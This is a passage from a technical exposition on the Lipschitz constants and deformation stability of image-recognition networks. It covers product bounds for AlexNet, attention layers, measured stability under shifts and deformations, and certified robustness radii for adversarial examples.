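The steep slope does not extend far, because the ratio of feature change to pixel change fell when the researchers took longer steps in the most sensitive direction. That direction also varied a lot from photograph to photograph. Fifty images of random noise had clearly smaller local constants than fifty photographs of tench, a kind of fish, so testing only noise would have underestimated the constant.

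Both measured figures are lower bounds, since another image could give a larger value. The product is an upper bound that holds for every pair of inputs, including adversarial ones. AlexNet's true constant therefore lies between 1.44 and 2,510, and only the upper bound can support a guarantee.

The gap comes partly from mismatched layers, as in the example with fine and coarse detail, and partly from the ReLUs. In the product, each ReLU counts as preserving distances, although in practice it often shrinks them. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest observed stretch about twelvefold for AlexNet and more than 20,000-fold for GoogleNet.

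These numbers are meaningful only relative to the size of the features. If we divide all of AlexNet's features by 2,510 and multiply the classifier's weights by the same number, every prediction stays the same, but the product bound for the features falls to 1. Scattering's constant of 1 cannot come from such a rescaling, because its features keep nearly all the energy of the image. AlexNet's largest observed stretch of 0.0073 mostly reflects the small scale of its features compared with pixel values that run from 0 to 255, so it does not show that AlexNet is more stable than scattering.

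The product bound has the same weakness in later designs, although its factors differ. Each block of a residual network, for instance, computes x + φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L, where L = Lip(φ). Fifty blocks with L = 0.1 give a bound of about 117, and with L = 0.5 the bound is about 640 million. The nonlinear function can also contribute a factor slightly above 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

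### Why training lets the constants grow

Once a network classifies its training images correctly, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles both the Lipschitz constant of the scores and the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the runner-up. The larger margin lowers the usual training loss further. This scaling alone does not reduce robustness, because the margin grows by the same factor as the constant. But the loss has no term that penalizes a large constant, so training can increase the constant even when doing so fits the data only slightly better.

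Random noise in training also pushes the spectral norm up. Each weight adjustment is based on a small random batch of examples, so it contains an error. For example, a matrix that scales each of two directions by a factor of 1 has a spectral norm of 1. If an error raises the first factor to 1.1, the norm becomes 1.1, but if an error of the same size lowers it to 0.9, the norm stays at 1 because the second factor is still 1. When both errors are equally likely, they average to zero, but the average norm rises to 1.05.

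In Luo and colleagues' mathematical model of training, this effect appears as a term that is never negative. A second term follows the average direction of the weight adjustments and can raise or lower the norm, and a third produces random fluctuations. The model describes the product of layer norms, so it explains why the upper bound tends to grow, but the true constant does not necessarily grow as fast.

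### Tighter bounds and their cost

A better calculation might bring AlexNet's 2,510 close to 1.44, but the exact constant is hard to compute. It is the largest slope over all inputs, and the slope depends on which ReLUs are active. A computer can check the roughly one million on-off patterns of twenty ReLUs one by one, but three hundred ReLUs have more than 10⁹⁰ patterns, which is too many to check this way.

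There is probably no fast way to compute the Lipschitz constant of every network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so a fast method for all such networks would also solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even estimating the constant of a three-layer ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard in the worst case, because it is hard to tell whether the constant is zero. If we add a ReLU to the output of a two-layer network, the result is zero everywhere unless the original output is positive for some input, and finding out whether such an input exists is already NP-hard. An estimate within any factor would settle this question, because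 it would be zero exactly when the constant is zero.

These theorems concern the worst networks, so they leave room for useful bounds on particular ones. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, corrects the product for mismatch between neighbouring layers. For each pair of layers, it measures how well the ReLUs in between could line up the direction the first layer amplifies most with the direction the second amplifies most. In high dimension, two random directions are almost perpendicular, because the products of their coordinates are positive as often as negative and cancel. A ReLU layer can at best keep the positive products and drop the negative ones, leaving a sum that approaches 1/π. If every layer amplified one direction far more than all others and these directions were random, each ReLU layer would lower the bound by a factor of about π.

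Five linear layers have four ReLU layers between them, and π⁴ is about 97. For AlexNet, dividing by this factor would reduce 2,510 to about 26, still 18 times the largest measured slope. Scaman and Virmaux call the idealized case the best improvement their method can hope to achieve, since real layers amplify several directions strongly and their directions are not independent.

LipSDP, a 2019 method that Luo and colleagues review, treats all layers together. If the input of a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some r with the same sign and no greater size, so r(a − r) is never negative. LipSDP applies this inequality to every neuron and searches for a weighted sum of the inequalities that proves ‖output change‖² ≤ t ‖input change‖². The smallest t for which such a sum exists gives a valid Lipschitz constant √t. Finding it means solving a semidefinite program (an optimization over matrices)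 whose matrix has a row for every neuron.

That makes the method computationally demanding. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use a refined version of it to bound the slope near one input, with a test that can confirm that the bound is exact. They describe these programs as intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs (AlexNet has hundreds of thousands), so they build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

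*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives an exact method for small networks. It represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses a standard solver for the search. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis did not expect the method to scale to the largest image classifiers, and recommended it mainly for checking faster methods. Their version measures distances by the sum of pixel changes or by the largest one, so its results are not directly comparable with the constants for AlexNet.

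Sampling takes less computation. A method called CLEVER computes slopes at random points near an input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest slope. Because the result is an estimate, it cannot certify robustness. Luo and colleagues explain these and other algorithms in their chapter on estimation, but they report no measured constant for any current large network. The figures for AlexNet and GoogleNet are therefore best read as showing how loose the product is, and they are weak evidence about the networks of 2026.

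### A deformation bound for learned filters

Bietti and Mairal prove a bound that, unlike Wiatowski and Bölcskei's, depends on the network's architecture. Each layer of Bietti and Mairal's network collects the patch of values around every position, applies a fixed nonlinear map to each patch separately, and blurs the result with a Gaussian window whose width σ_k grows from layer to layer. They also assume that the input has already been blurred at width σ_0, as any camera image has.

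The nonlinear map sends a patch to a point in an infinite-dimensional space. Like the modulus in scattering, it is nonexpansive and commutes with deformations. Only the collecting and the blurring can cause errors. Suppose no patch reaches further than κ times the width of the preceding blur, so that a value in the patch lies at most κσ from the centre. A deformation changes that offset by at most κσ‖∇τ‖∞. The values have gone through a blur of width σ, so moving one by the small fraction κ‖∇τ‖∞ of that width hardly changes it. Adding one error per layer, as in Mallat's proof, gives for n layers and ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2

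‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ (C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σ_n) ‖τ‖∞) ‖f‖.

The last blur width σ_n corresponds to the averaging scale 2^J. For images, C₁ grows like κ³. Larger patches reach a given final width in fewer layers, but this reduces the total by only a factor of log κ, so the total grows like κ³/log κ. Raising κ from 3 to 7 makes it about seven times as large. This favours deep networks with small patches, which designers of convolutional networks also came to build.

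Bietti and Mairal computed a two-layer version on handwritten digits. The features changed almost in proportion to the size of the deformation, and they could be less stable with patches seven pixels wide than with patches three pixels wide. Digits with different labels were always further apart on average than digits with the same label, which were further apart than slightly deformed copies of one digit.

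Unlike Mallat's theorem, this one depends on the finest detail in the signal. If σ_0 shrinks while the final width stays the same, the number of layers n must grow like log(1/σ_0). This matters little for digital images. Mallat's theorem avoids the growth by relying on the frequency bands of wavelets, but learned filters need not be arranged in such bands.

So far nothing in Φ is learned. The learned part enters as a function g that turns the features into a score by a weighted sum. The infinite-dimensional space is so large that many trained convolutional networks, with suitable smooth nonlinear functions, are weighted sums of this kind. Their scores therefore satisfy

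|g(L_τ f) − g(f)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖,

where ‖g‖ is the smallest norm of weights that represent g. A network inherits the stability of Φ to the extent that ‖g‖ is small.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on ‖g‖. If two slightly deformed versions of an image belong to different classes and their scores must differ by at least γ, then ‖g‖ must be at least γ divided by the small distance between their features. Some tasks therefore require an unstable function, whatever the architecture or training method.

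Bietti and Mairal bound ‖g‖ for a trained network by the norms of the weights in each layer. For a suitable nonlinear function, ‖g‖ ≤ 1 if all the norms are at most 1. If the norms exceed 1, the bound can become very large. For example, with two layers, an exponential nonlinear function, norms of 2 in both layers and 1 in the final weighted sum, the bound on ‖g‖² is about 3 × 10³⁴. The true norm may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees little once training has let the weights grow.

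ReLU networks fall outside this space because the ReLU has a corner at zero. For them, Bietti and Mairal prove a direct bound with the product of spectral norms in place of ‖g‖:

|g(L_τ f) − g(f)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_n‖ (C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σ_n) ‖τ‖∞) ‖f‖,

where w contains the weights of the final sum and W_k those of layer k. This has the form of Mallat's guarantee, and it holds for trained filters. Its weakness is again the product.

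AlexNet illustrates the scale of the problem, although its pooling differs from the theorem's Gaussian blur. With a product of 2,510 and five layers, the bound's first term allows a one percent stretch to change the features by 2,510 × 6 × 0.01 C₁ ‖f‖ ≈ 150 C₁ ‖f‖. In the million pairs that Zou and colleagues sampled, unrelated photographs of equal norm had features at most about 0.015 ‖f‖ apart. Unless C₁ is below about 0.0001, the bound allows a one percent stretch to change the features more than replacing the photograph with an unrelated one would.

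Bietti and Mairal conclude that standard training makes these norms hard to control. They suspect that the norms of ordinary trained networks are large, because tiny adversarial changes to an image so easily mislead them. Their alternative is the convolutional kernel network, which approximates Φ with finitely many channels by projecting each layer's points onto a smaller space. A projection is nonexpansive, so the deformation bound survives, at the price of some information about the signal. Only the weights of the final sum then affect the size of the guarantee, and an ordinary penalty on large weights keeps them small. (Other networks limit the constant of every layer during training.)

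### Attention has no finite constant at all

Vision transformers, which compete with convolutional networks in image recognition, do not even have a finite Lipschitz constant. A typical one cuts an image into 196 squares and turns each into a vector called a token. Its attention layers apply a linear map to the tokens, then replace each token with a weighted average of the results. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to the exponential of a dot product between the two, so similar tokens count for more.

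If three tokens are the numbers R, −R and x, and the weight between two tokens is proportional to the exponential of their product, then at x = 0 the token x gives equal weight to all three, and their weighted average is 0. When x rises slightly, the weight on R grows, the weight on −R falls, and the average rises by about (2R² + 1)/3 times the change in x. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without bound, so no constant covers every R. A ReLU network cannot behave like this, because it has only finitely many on-off patterns and therefore finitely many slopes.

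*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any p-norm, including the usual Euclidean norm. When one token is zero, its sensitivity grows in proportion to the variance of the others, as in the example.

Pixel values are bounded, however, and *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) shows that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of tokens, with a constant that depends on the set's diameter. Later papers made this explicit. Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues from 2024 for n tokens within a ball of radius R:

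√3 ‖W_V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^{1/2}.

Here W_V is the linear map that the layer applies to the tokens before averaging, and A combines the matrices that enter the dot product. If both have norm 1, the bound for one attention layer with a single set of weights and 196 tokens is about 54 at R = 1 and about 4,850 at R = 10. Each layer also adds its input to its output, which raises the bound at R = 1 to about 55. Twelve layers therefore have a product bound of 55¹², or nearly 10²¹, even if all tokens stay within radius 1.

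A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues uses the actual attention weights at a given input. The weights are most sensitive when a token divides its attention equally between two others, and their sensitivity is zero when all attention goes to one token. When attention is spread evenly over n tokens, the sensitivity is 1/n. The bound can therefore be much smaller than one that assumes the worst weights, but it holds only near the given input.

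Most transformers rescale each token to a standard size before attention, which keeps R fixed. But the rescaling step itself has a large slope for tokens whose entries are nearly equal, because it magnifies their small differences. Another remedy is to make the attention weights depend on the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* shows that, with suitably matched matrices, such a layer has a finite Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the size of the inputs.

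## How stable are trained networks to deformations when measured?

A network without a useful proof of stability may still be stable. For instance, the steepest slope measured for AlexNet was far below its proved upper bound. Researchers test stability by deforming images and measuring how much the features change. These tests can reveal instability but cannot rule it out, because they cover only the images and deformations tested. Most also report an average, whereas Mallat's theorem bounds the worst case.

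### Networks with and without pooling

Early convolutional networks had a pooling layer after every few layers of filters. Pooling replaces each small block of values with its average or maximum, and designers believed this made a network insensitive to small distortions. Later designs dropped most pooling layers and were at least as accurate. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, therefore measured what pooling contributes.

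They trained variants of VGG, a 2014 network design with filters three pixels wide, on two standard image collections, ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (pictures 32 pixels across in ten classes). To deform an ImageNet photograph, they laid a five by five grid of control points over it, moved each point at random by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and interpolated smoothly between the points. For CIFAR-10, they used a three by three grid and moved the points by up to 2 pixels.

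The researchers measured the change in a layer's features by the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. They divided this by the median distance between the features of two randomly chosen images. A result of 0 means the deformation doesn't change the direction of the feature vector, and a result of 1 means it moves the features as far as replacing the image with another one typically does. They averaged each figure over 128 images and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

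Before training, with random weights, networks with max pooling were less sensitive to deformation than networks without it. Training raised the sensitivity of the pooled networks and lowered that of the others, until both had nearly the same sensitivity at every layer. On CIFAR-10 this happened with five ways of reducing the resolution, including one that discards three of every four values. Pooling therefore gives a network more initial stability than the task requires, which makes sense if some deformations change the correct label, such as one that bends a 1 into a 7. With random labels on the CIFAR-10 images, the designs no longer reached similar sensitivities, so the similarity depends on the real labels and not only on the images.

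Smooth filters account for much of the stability that remains after training. Ruderman and colleagues measured smoothness by summing the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights. In one dimension, the smooth filter (1, 2, 1) scores 0.5 and the oscillating filter (1, −2, 1) scores 1.5. Random filters in their networks scored about 1.87, and training lowered the score in every design. A smooth filter works roughly like a coarser filter followed by a blur, and blurring also keeps the deformation error small in Bietti and Mairal's bound.

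Two further experiments suggest that filter smoothness causes stability. Blurring the random filters of an untrained network made its features more stable. The researchers also trained networks on artificial tasks in which each class consisted of deformed copies of a single handwritten digit. Networks trained on stronger deformations learned smoother filters.

In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022), Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues later confirmed this smoothing, but only in some layers. In an 11-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters of layers 2 to 6 became smooth and those of layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. On ImageNet, the filters became smooth in every layer except the first. To find the source of the remaining stability, they shuffled the connections between channels but left each filter intact. The shuffled networks kept only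 part of their stability. The lost part depends on combining channels with related filters. If one filter matches a pattern and another matches the same pattern slightly rotated, the sum of their responses changes little when the pattern rotates. A standard scattering network can't gain stability this way because it never adds channels together.

### Deformations compared with noise

A network may be insensitive to deformations only because it is insensitive to everything. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, therefore compared a network's response to smooth deformations with its response to random noise. If Φ(x) is the network's output for an image x, their relative stability is

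R_f = median ‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖² / median ‖Φ(x + η) − Φ(x)‖².

The noise η has the same norm as the average change in pixel values that the deformations cause. A network f with R_f = 1 responds to a smooth deformation as it does to any other change of that size. With R_f = 0.01, its output moves a tenth as far under deformation as under noise, since R_f compares squared distances. Multiplying all outputs by a constant leaves R_f unchanged, so it avoids the scale problem that made AlexNet's constants hard to interpret.

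The deformations come from the most random distribution that has a given average distortion. On a picture with coordinates u and v between 0 and 1, the horizontal displacement is

τ_u(u, v) = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv), summed over positive i and j with i² + j² ≤ c²,

where the C_ij are independent Gaussian numbers with variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical displacement has the same form. T controls the size of the deformation and c the fineness of its ripples. The sines vanish at the edges, so nothing leaves the picture. Petrini and colleagues set the typical displacement to one pixel, because results for much smaller displacements depend on how the software interpolates between pixels.

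Training lowered R_f from close to 1 to generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for two strong designs, ResNet and EfficientNet, on four image collections. These networks needed about a thousand training images before R_f began to fall. Convolution alone does not produce this drop. LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, ended at about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and above 1 on the other collections. Training raised R_f in a network without convolutions, where every unit connects to every pixel.

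Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that a network misclassified was approximately

test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

This formula gives a test error of about 6 percent at R_f = 0.1 and 2 percent at R_f = 0.01. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and test error was 0.97. Petrini and colleagues also looked at the numerator and denominator of R_f separately, dividing each by the typical squared distance between the outputs for two different images. This gives D_f, the sensitivity to deformation, and G_f, the sensitivity to noise. The table gives their correlations with test error.

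| Image collection | Deformation, D_f | Noise, G_f | Ratio, R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The well-known correlation of 0.97 is thus the highest of the five. On house numbers, plain sensitivity to deformation predicts error better than the ratio does, and on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet the ratio is only slightly better. The negative correlations for noise are more surprising, because they mean that more accurate networks respond more strongly to noise. Training therefore does not generally push networks toward the small Lipschitz constant that scattering has by design.

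### Does relative stability cause accuracy?

A correlation across architectures cannot settle this. The 15 networks differ in depth, size and design, and more training data lowers both R_f and the error. For example, an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 had a lower R_f and error than the same design trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The lower R_f may have reduced the error, or the additional images may have lowered both independently.

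Petrini and colleagues propose that relative stability helps a network learn from fewer examples. Suppose two training images with different labels lie close to the class boundary but differ by a large deformation. A network that is insensitive to the deformation represents them as near neighbours, so its output must change steeply between them. The same steep change applies all along the boundary, which improves accuracy but also makes the network more sensitive to noise.

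Tomasini and colleagues found a simpler source of noise sensitivity. On a dark background, a ReLU removes the negative noise values that would otherwise cancel the positive ones when many independent values are averaged. Noise with standard deviation σ then has a mean of about 0.4σ, which averaging does not remove. Pooling after ReLUs therefore makes a network less sensitive to displacement and more sensitive to noise.

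The researchers analysed this effect in an artificial task, where each image has two bright pixels and the label depends on whether the distance between them exceeds a fixed length. Networks trained on this task showed the same correlations as networks trained on photographs. Let A be the width of the input region that affects one value in a layer. In simple networks for this task, G_f grows in proportion to A, while D_f falls like 1/A² if the layers keep every value and like 1/A if they subsample. Doubling A therefore divides R_f by eight in the first case and by four in the second. On this account, pooling can make a network more sensitive to noise even if the boundaries between classes are no sharper. The correlations also persisted when the researchers added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, so they do not depend on training with clean images.

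A direct test would be to lower R_f without changing the architecture or the amount of data and check whether the test error falls. Petrini and colleagues trained a ResNet on randomly deformed images, which made it somewhat more stable, but for this experiment they report values of R_f, not test error. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) concludes only that networks that are more invariant to deformations tend to perform better. The thesis also examines fully connected networks, which become less stable with training, and finds that a method with fixed features can be the better choice in that case.

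### One-pixel shifts and subsampling

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they cropped a square from each photograph and moved the crop by one pixel, three standard networks changed their top answer for 6 to 7 percent of the images. When they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed the top answer for 18 to 20 percent. With other trained copies of such networks, the figure was close to 30 percent.

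Petrini and colleagues reply that small photographs on black backgrounds look unlike the training images, and that moving a crop changes the picture's content as well as its position. The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. R_f measures the typical movement of the output, but even a small movement can change the answer if the top two scores are nearly equal.

The sensitivity to shifts comes largely from subsampling. Convolved features move with the image, so their total over all positions stays the same. But most networks repeatedly discard values, for instance by keeping every second one. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), treated as a circle. Max pooling takes the larger of each pair of neighbours and then keeps every second result:

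| Step | Original signal | Signal shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of neighbours, every second value kept | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| The same, with a blur before discarding values | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) |

A one-pixel shift doubles the total from 2 to 4 without the blur, but leaves it at 3 with the blur. In general, by the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal only if there are more than two per cycle of its highest frequency. After subsampling, frequencies too high to meet this condition look like lower ones, an effect called aliasing, and how they appear depends on where the samples fall. Scattering networks largely avoid aliasing because the blur φ_J removes the high frequencies before the network discards any positions.

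Zhang added a blur before each subsampling step in a 50-layer ResNet. The share of ImageNet photographs for which the network gave the same answer at two different shifts rose from 89.2 to 91.3 percent, and its accuracy rose from 76.2 to 77.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, with no shifted images in training, the blur raised the agreement of a VGG network from 88.1 to 96.3 percent. When Zhang let training adjust the blur, agreement fell. Ordinary training does not optimize for stability to shifts or for a small Lipschitz constant.

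Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with small photographs on a black background and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15 percent of the predictions. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. For example, blurring a single spike with weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and keeping every second value gives (4, 4) or (1, 6, 1), depending on where the spike sits. Both sum to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, they become (0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). So even with a perfect blur, whether a shift matters depends on the learned weights.

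Training on shifted images helps mainly with pictures like those in the training set. Azulay and Weiss ranked photographs by similarity to the closest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, but it did so nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical. Removing all subsampling made a small network exactly invariant to shifts of any picture, but they considered this too computationally demanding for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a method that needs less computation. It uses the values themselves to select which grid of values to keep, so the grid moves with the image. This gives exact invariance to circular shifts, where whatever leaves one side of the picture re-enters on the other.

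### When max pooling acts like a modulus

*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) shows that max pooling in the first layer of a trained network can do much the same job as the modulus in a scattering network. Many first-layer filters in AlexNet resemble Gabor filters, which are sinusoidal waves multiplied by a Gaussian. Such a filter V is the real part of a complex filter W, obtained by doubling V's response to the frequencies on one side of zero and removing the rest. At each point, V's output is the magnitude of W's output multiplied by the cosine of the phase of W's output.

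As with wavelets, a small shift changes the phase much more than the magnitude. Leterme and colleagues bound the relative change in the magnitude under a shift h by ε(|h₁| + |h₂|)/2, where ε is the width of the frequency band that W covers in each direction. For a band of width π/8 and a shift of one pixel, the bound is about 20 percent.

Taking the maximum over neighbouring positions recovers the magnitude if the phase takes many different values across them. AlexNet pools over three by three positions. If the nine phases are evenly spaced, 40 degrees apart, one is always within 20 degrees of the peak. The maximum is then at least cos 20° ≈ 0.94 times the magnitude, if the magnitude hardly varies over the window. But AlexNet computes its first layer only at every fourth pixel. For a filter of vertical stripes with a period of four pixels, all nine phases are equal, and the maximum can be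 anything from the full magnitude down to its negative. The ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Shift stability therefore depends on a filter's frequency and orientation. Leterme and colleagues confirmed this with a fixed bank of wavelet-like filters covering the whole frequency range, finding that the pooled features were nearly invariant to shifts where they stayed close to the modulus. The result extends part of the wavelet analysis to ordinary networks, but only for shifts and only in the first layers. A narrow frequency band improves the bound for shifts, but at high frequencies it also makes a filter unstable under stretching.

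### Newer vision models

Much larger training sets have made answers more consistent since 2018. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a crop within a larger photograph, as a slight turn of the camera would, and tested models including DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. They checked whether the label stayed the same and whether the features kept the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for one-pixel shifts. Under "Worst", an image passes only if no allowed shift changes the result.

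| Network | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| AFC (designed to avoid aliasing) | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 94.7 |

The nearest-neighbour test is strict, since a tiny change in the features can change which of two almost equally close images is nearest. It still shows that the features can change while the label stays the same. The last row uses Shifman and Weiss's method, which scores every smaller crop of the image by a fixed rule and passes only the top-scoring one to the network. After a one-pixel shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels.

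Transformers also subsample, because they cut the image into squares at fixed positions. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests a small transformer called XCiT-Nano on ImageNet with circular shifts. A random shift left 83.7 percent of its predictions unchanged, compared with 99.2 percent for a version redesigned to avoid aliasing, which had the same accuracy. Under half-pixel shifts, the redesigned version kept 98.7 percent of its predictions, while the method that chooses the sampling grid based on the values kept 87.5 percent.

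Models that answer questions about images can still change their answers when an image is shifted. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images circularly by up to 16 pixels and asked the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model, multiple-choice questions about them. The shifts changed 6.2 percent of its answers, and 16.8 percent of the images had at least one shift that changed the answer. Measuring only accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes, because among about 28,000 shifted images, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 0.3 percentage points.

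Using a normalization like that of Ruderman and colleagues, Wani and colleagues found that shifting an image moved the features of the generated answer by about 4 percent of the distance between unrelated images, and rotating it by 30 degrees moved them by about 9 percent. A 30-degree rotation has ‖∇τ‖∞ ≈ 0.52, just above the limit of 1/2 in Mallat's theorem. Larger models were no more stable. In the Gemma 3 family, shifts changed 9.7 percent of the answers of the 4-billion-parameter model and 14.5 percent of those of the more accurate 12-billion-parameter model.

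### Worst-case deformations

An adversary can look for the most harmful deformation instead of drawing one at random. A small displacement τ changes the image f by about −τ · ∇f, so it changes the score of a class by about

−∫ g(x) τ(x) · ∇f(x) dx,

where g(x) is the sensitivity of the score to the brightness at x. Under a random τ, positive and negative contributions largely cancel. An adversary who knows g can choose the direction of τ at each point so that every contribution has the same sign.

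An adversary can gain more when the deformation has more free parameters. In the smoothest deformations that Petrini and colleagues used, with c = 3, eight random numbers determine τ. As long as the formula above is accurate, the worst deformation of a given size changes the score by √8 ≈ 2.8 times the root-mean-square change. With c = 30, there are 1,350 such numbers and the factor is about 37. A low R_f is therefore much stronger evidence of worst-case stability to broad, smooth deformations than to fine ripples.

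Ruderman and colleagues cite two studies, by Fawzi and Frossard in 2015 and by Kanbak and colleagues in 2017, which searched for harmful geometric transformations and found convolutional networks quite sensitive to them. Training on transformed images reduced this sensitivity. Even shifts alone can cause errors. XCiT-Nano classifies 70.4 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 50.9 percent when an adversary chooses the circular shift. The accuracy of the version without aliasing drops only from 70.5 to 69.9 percent. With shifts of up to nine pixels, a random shift changed DINOv2's label for about 4 percent of the images, and the worst shift changed it for about 16 percent.

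The worst case over whole-pixel shifts can be measured exactly by trying every shift. Zhang did this on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 1,024 possible circular shifts. Smooth deformations form a continuous family, so a search can miss a harmful one, and ruling one out requires a proof.

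## Do stable features protect a classifier from adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A nonexpansive representation limits how far the alteration can move the features, but it does not constrain the classifier applied to them. If the classifier's weights are large, or if two classes lie close together in feature space, a tiny movement can still change the answer.

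### From margin to certified radius

Suppose a linear classifier gives class k the score w_k · Φ(f) + c_k and predicts the class a with the highest score. Its margin over another class b is

m_b = (w_a − w_b) · Φ(f) + c_a − c_b.

Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes this margin by (w_a − w_b) · (Φ(f + δ) − Φ(f)). A dot product is at most the product of the two norms, and a nonexpansive Φ moves the features by at most ‖δ‖, so the margin falls by at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ ‖δ‖. Class b therefore cannot overtake a while ‖δ‖ is below m_b/‖w_a − w_b‖. The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all other classes:

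r(f) = min over b ≠ a of m_b / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) proves this for any nonexpansive map followed by a linear layer.

A margin of 0.5 and a weight difference of norm 20 give a certified radius of 0.5/20 = 0.025. If a third class trails the top class by 0.6 but its weight difference has norm 30, the radius falls to 0.6/30 = 0.02, so the runner-up does not always set the radius.

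A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If these are scaled between 0 and 1, then within a radius of 0.025 one value can change by about 6 of the 255 brightness levels, or all of them by about a tenth of a level. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 is allowed to change every value by 8 levels, which is a distance of 1.74, about 70 times the radius. With the same weights, the classifier would need a margin of about 35 to certify that distance.

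A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confidently wrong classifier stays wrong throughout the certified region. A small certified radius also does not prove that a small attack exists. For a linear classifier on raw pixels, the radius is the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary. With scattering features it is only a lower bound on that distance, because there may be no small change to the image that moves the features straight towards the boundary.

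### Why raw Lipschitz constants cannot be compared

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes no decision and multiplies the margins and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. Here are two imaginary networks, one of them in two versions:

| Network | Lipschitz constant of the score difference | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
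| A, with scores multiplied by 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

B's Lipschitz constant is 50 times as large as A's, but its radius is ten times as large because the radius depends only on the ratio of margin to constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) explains that, for the same reason, a training method that enlarges the margin may not move the decision boundary away from the data. Brau and colleagues add that a nonexpansive network trained without regard to its margins gives valid certificates with radii close to zero.

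Large final weights often weaken the robustness guarantee. When Singla and colleagues left these weights unconstrained, their norms became large and the certificates shrank, which means the norms had grown faster than the margins. Scattering features encourage large weights because the second-order coefficients are small, and a classifier that relies on them has to amplify them. At J = 3, these coefficients hold 1.54 percent of a photograph's energy, so their combined norm is about 12 percent of the image's.

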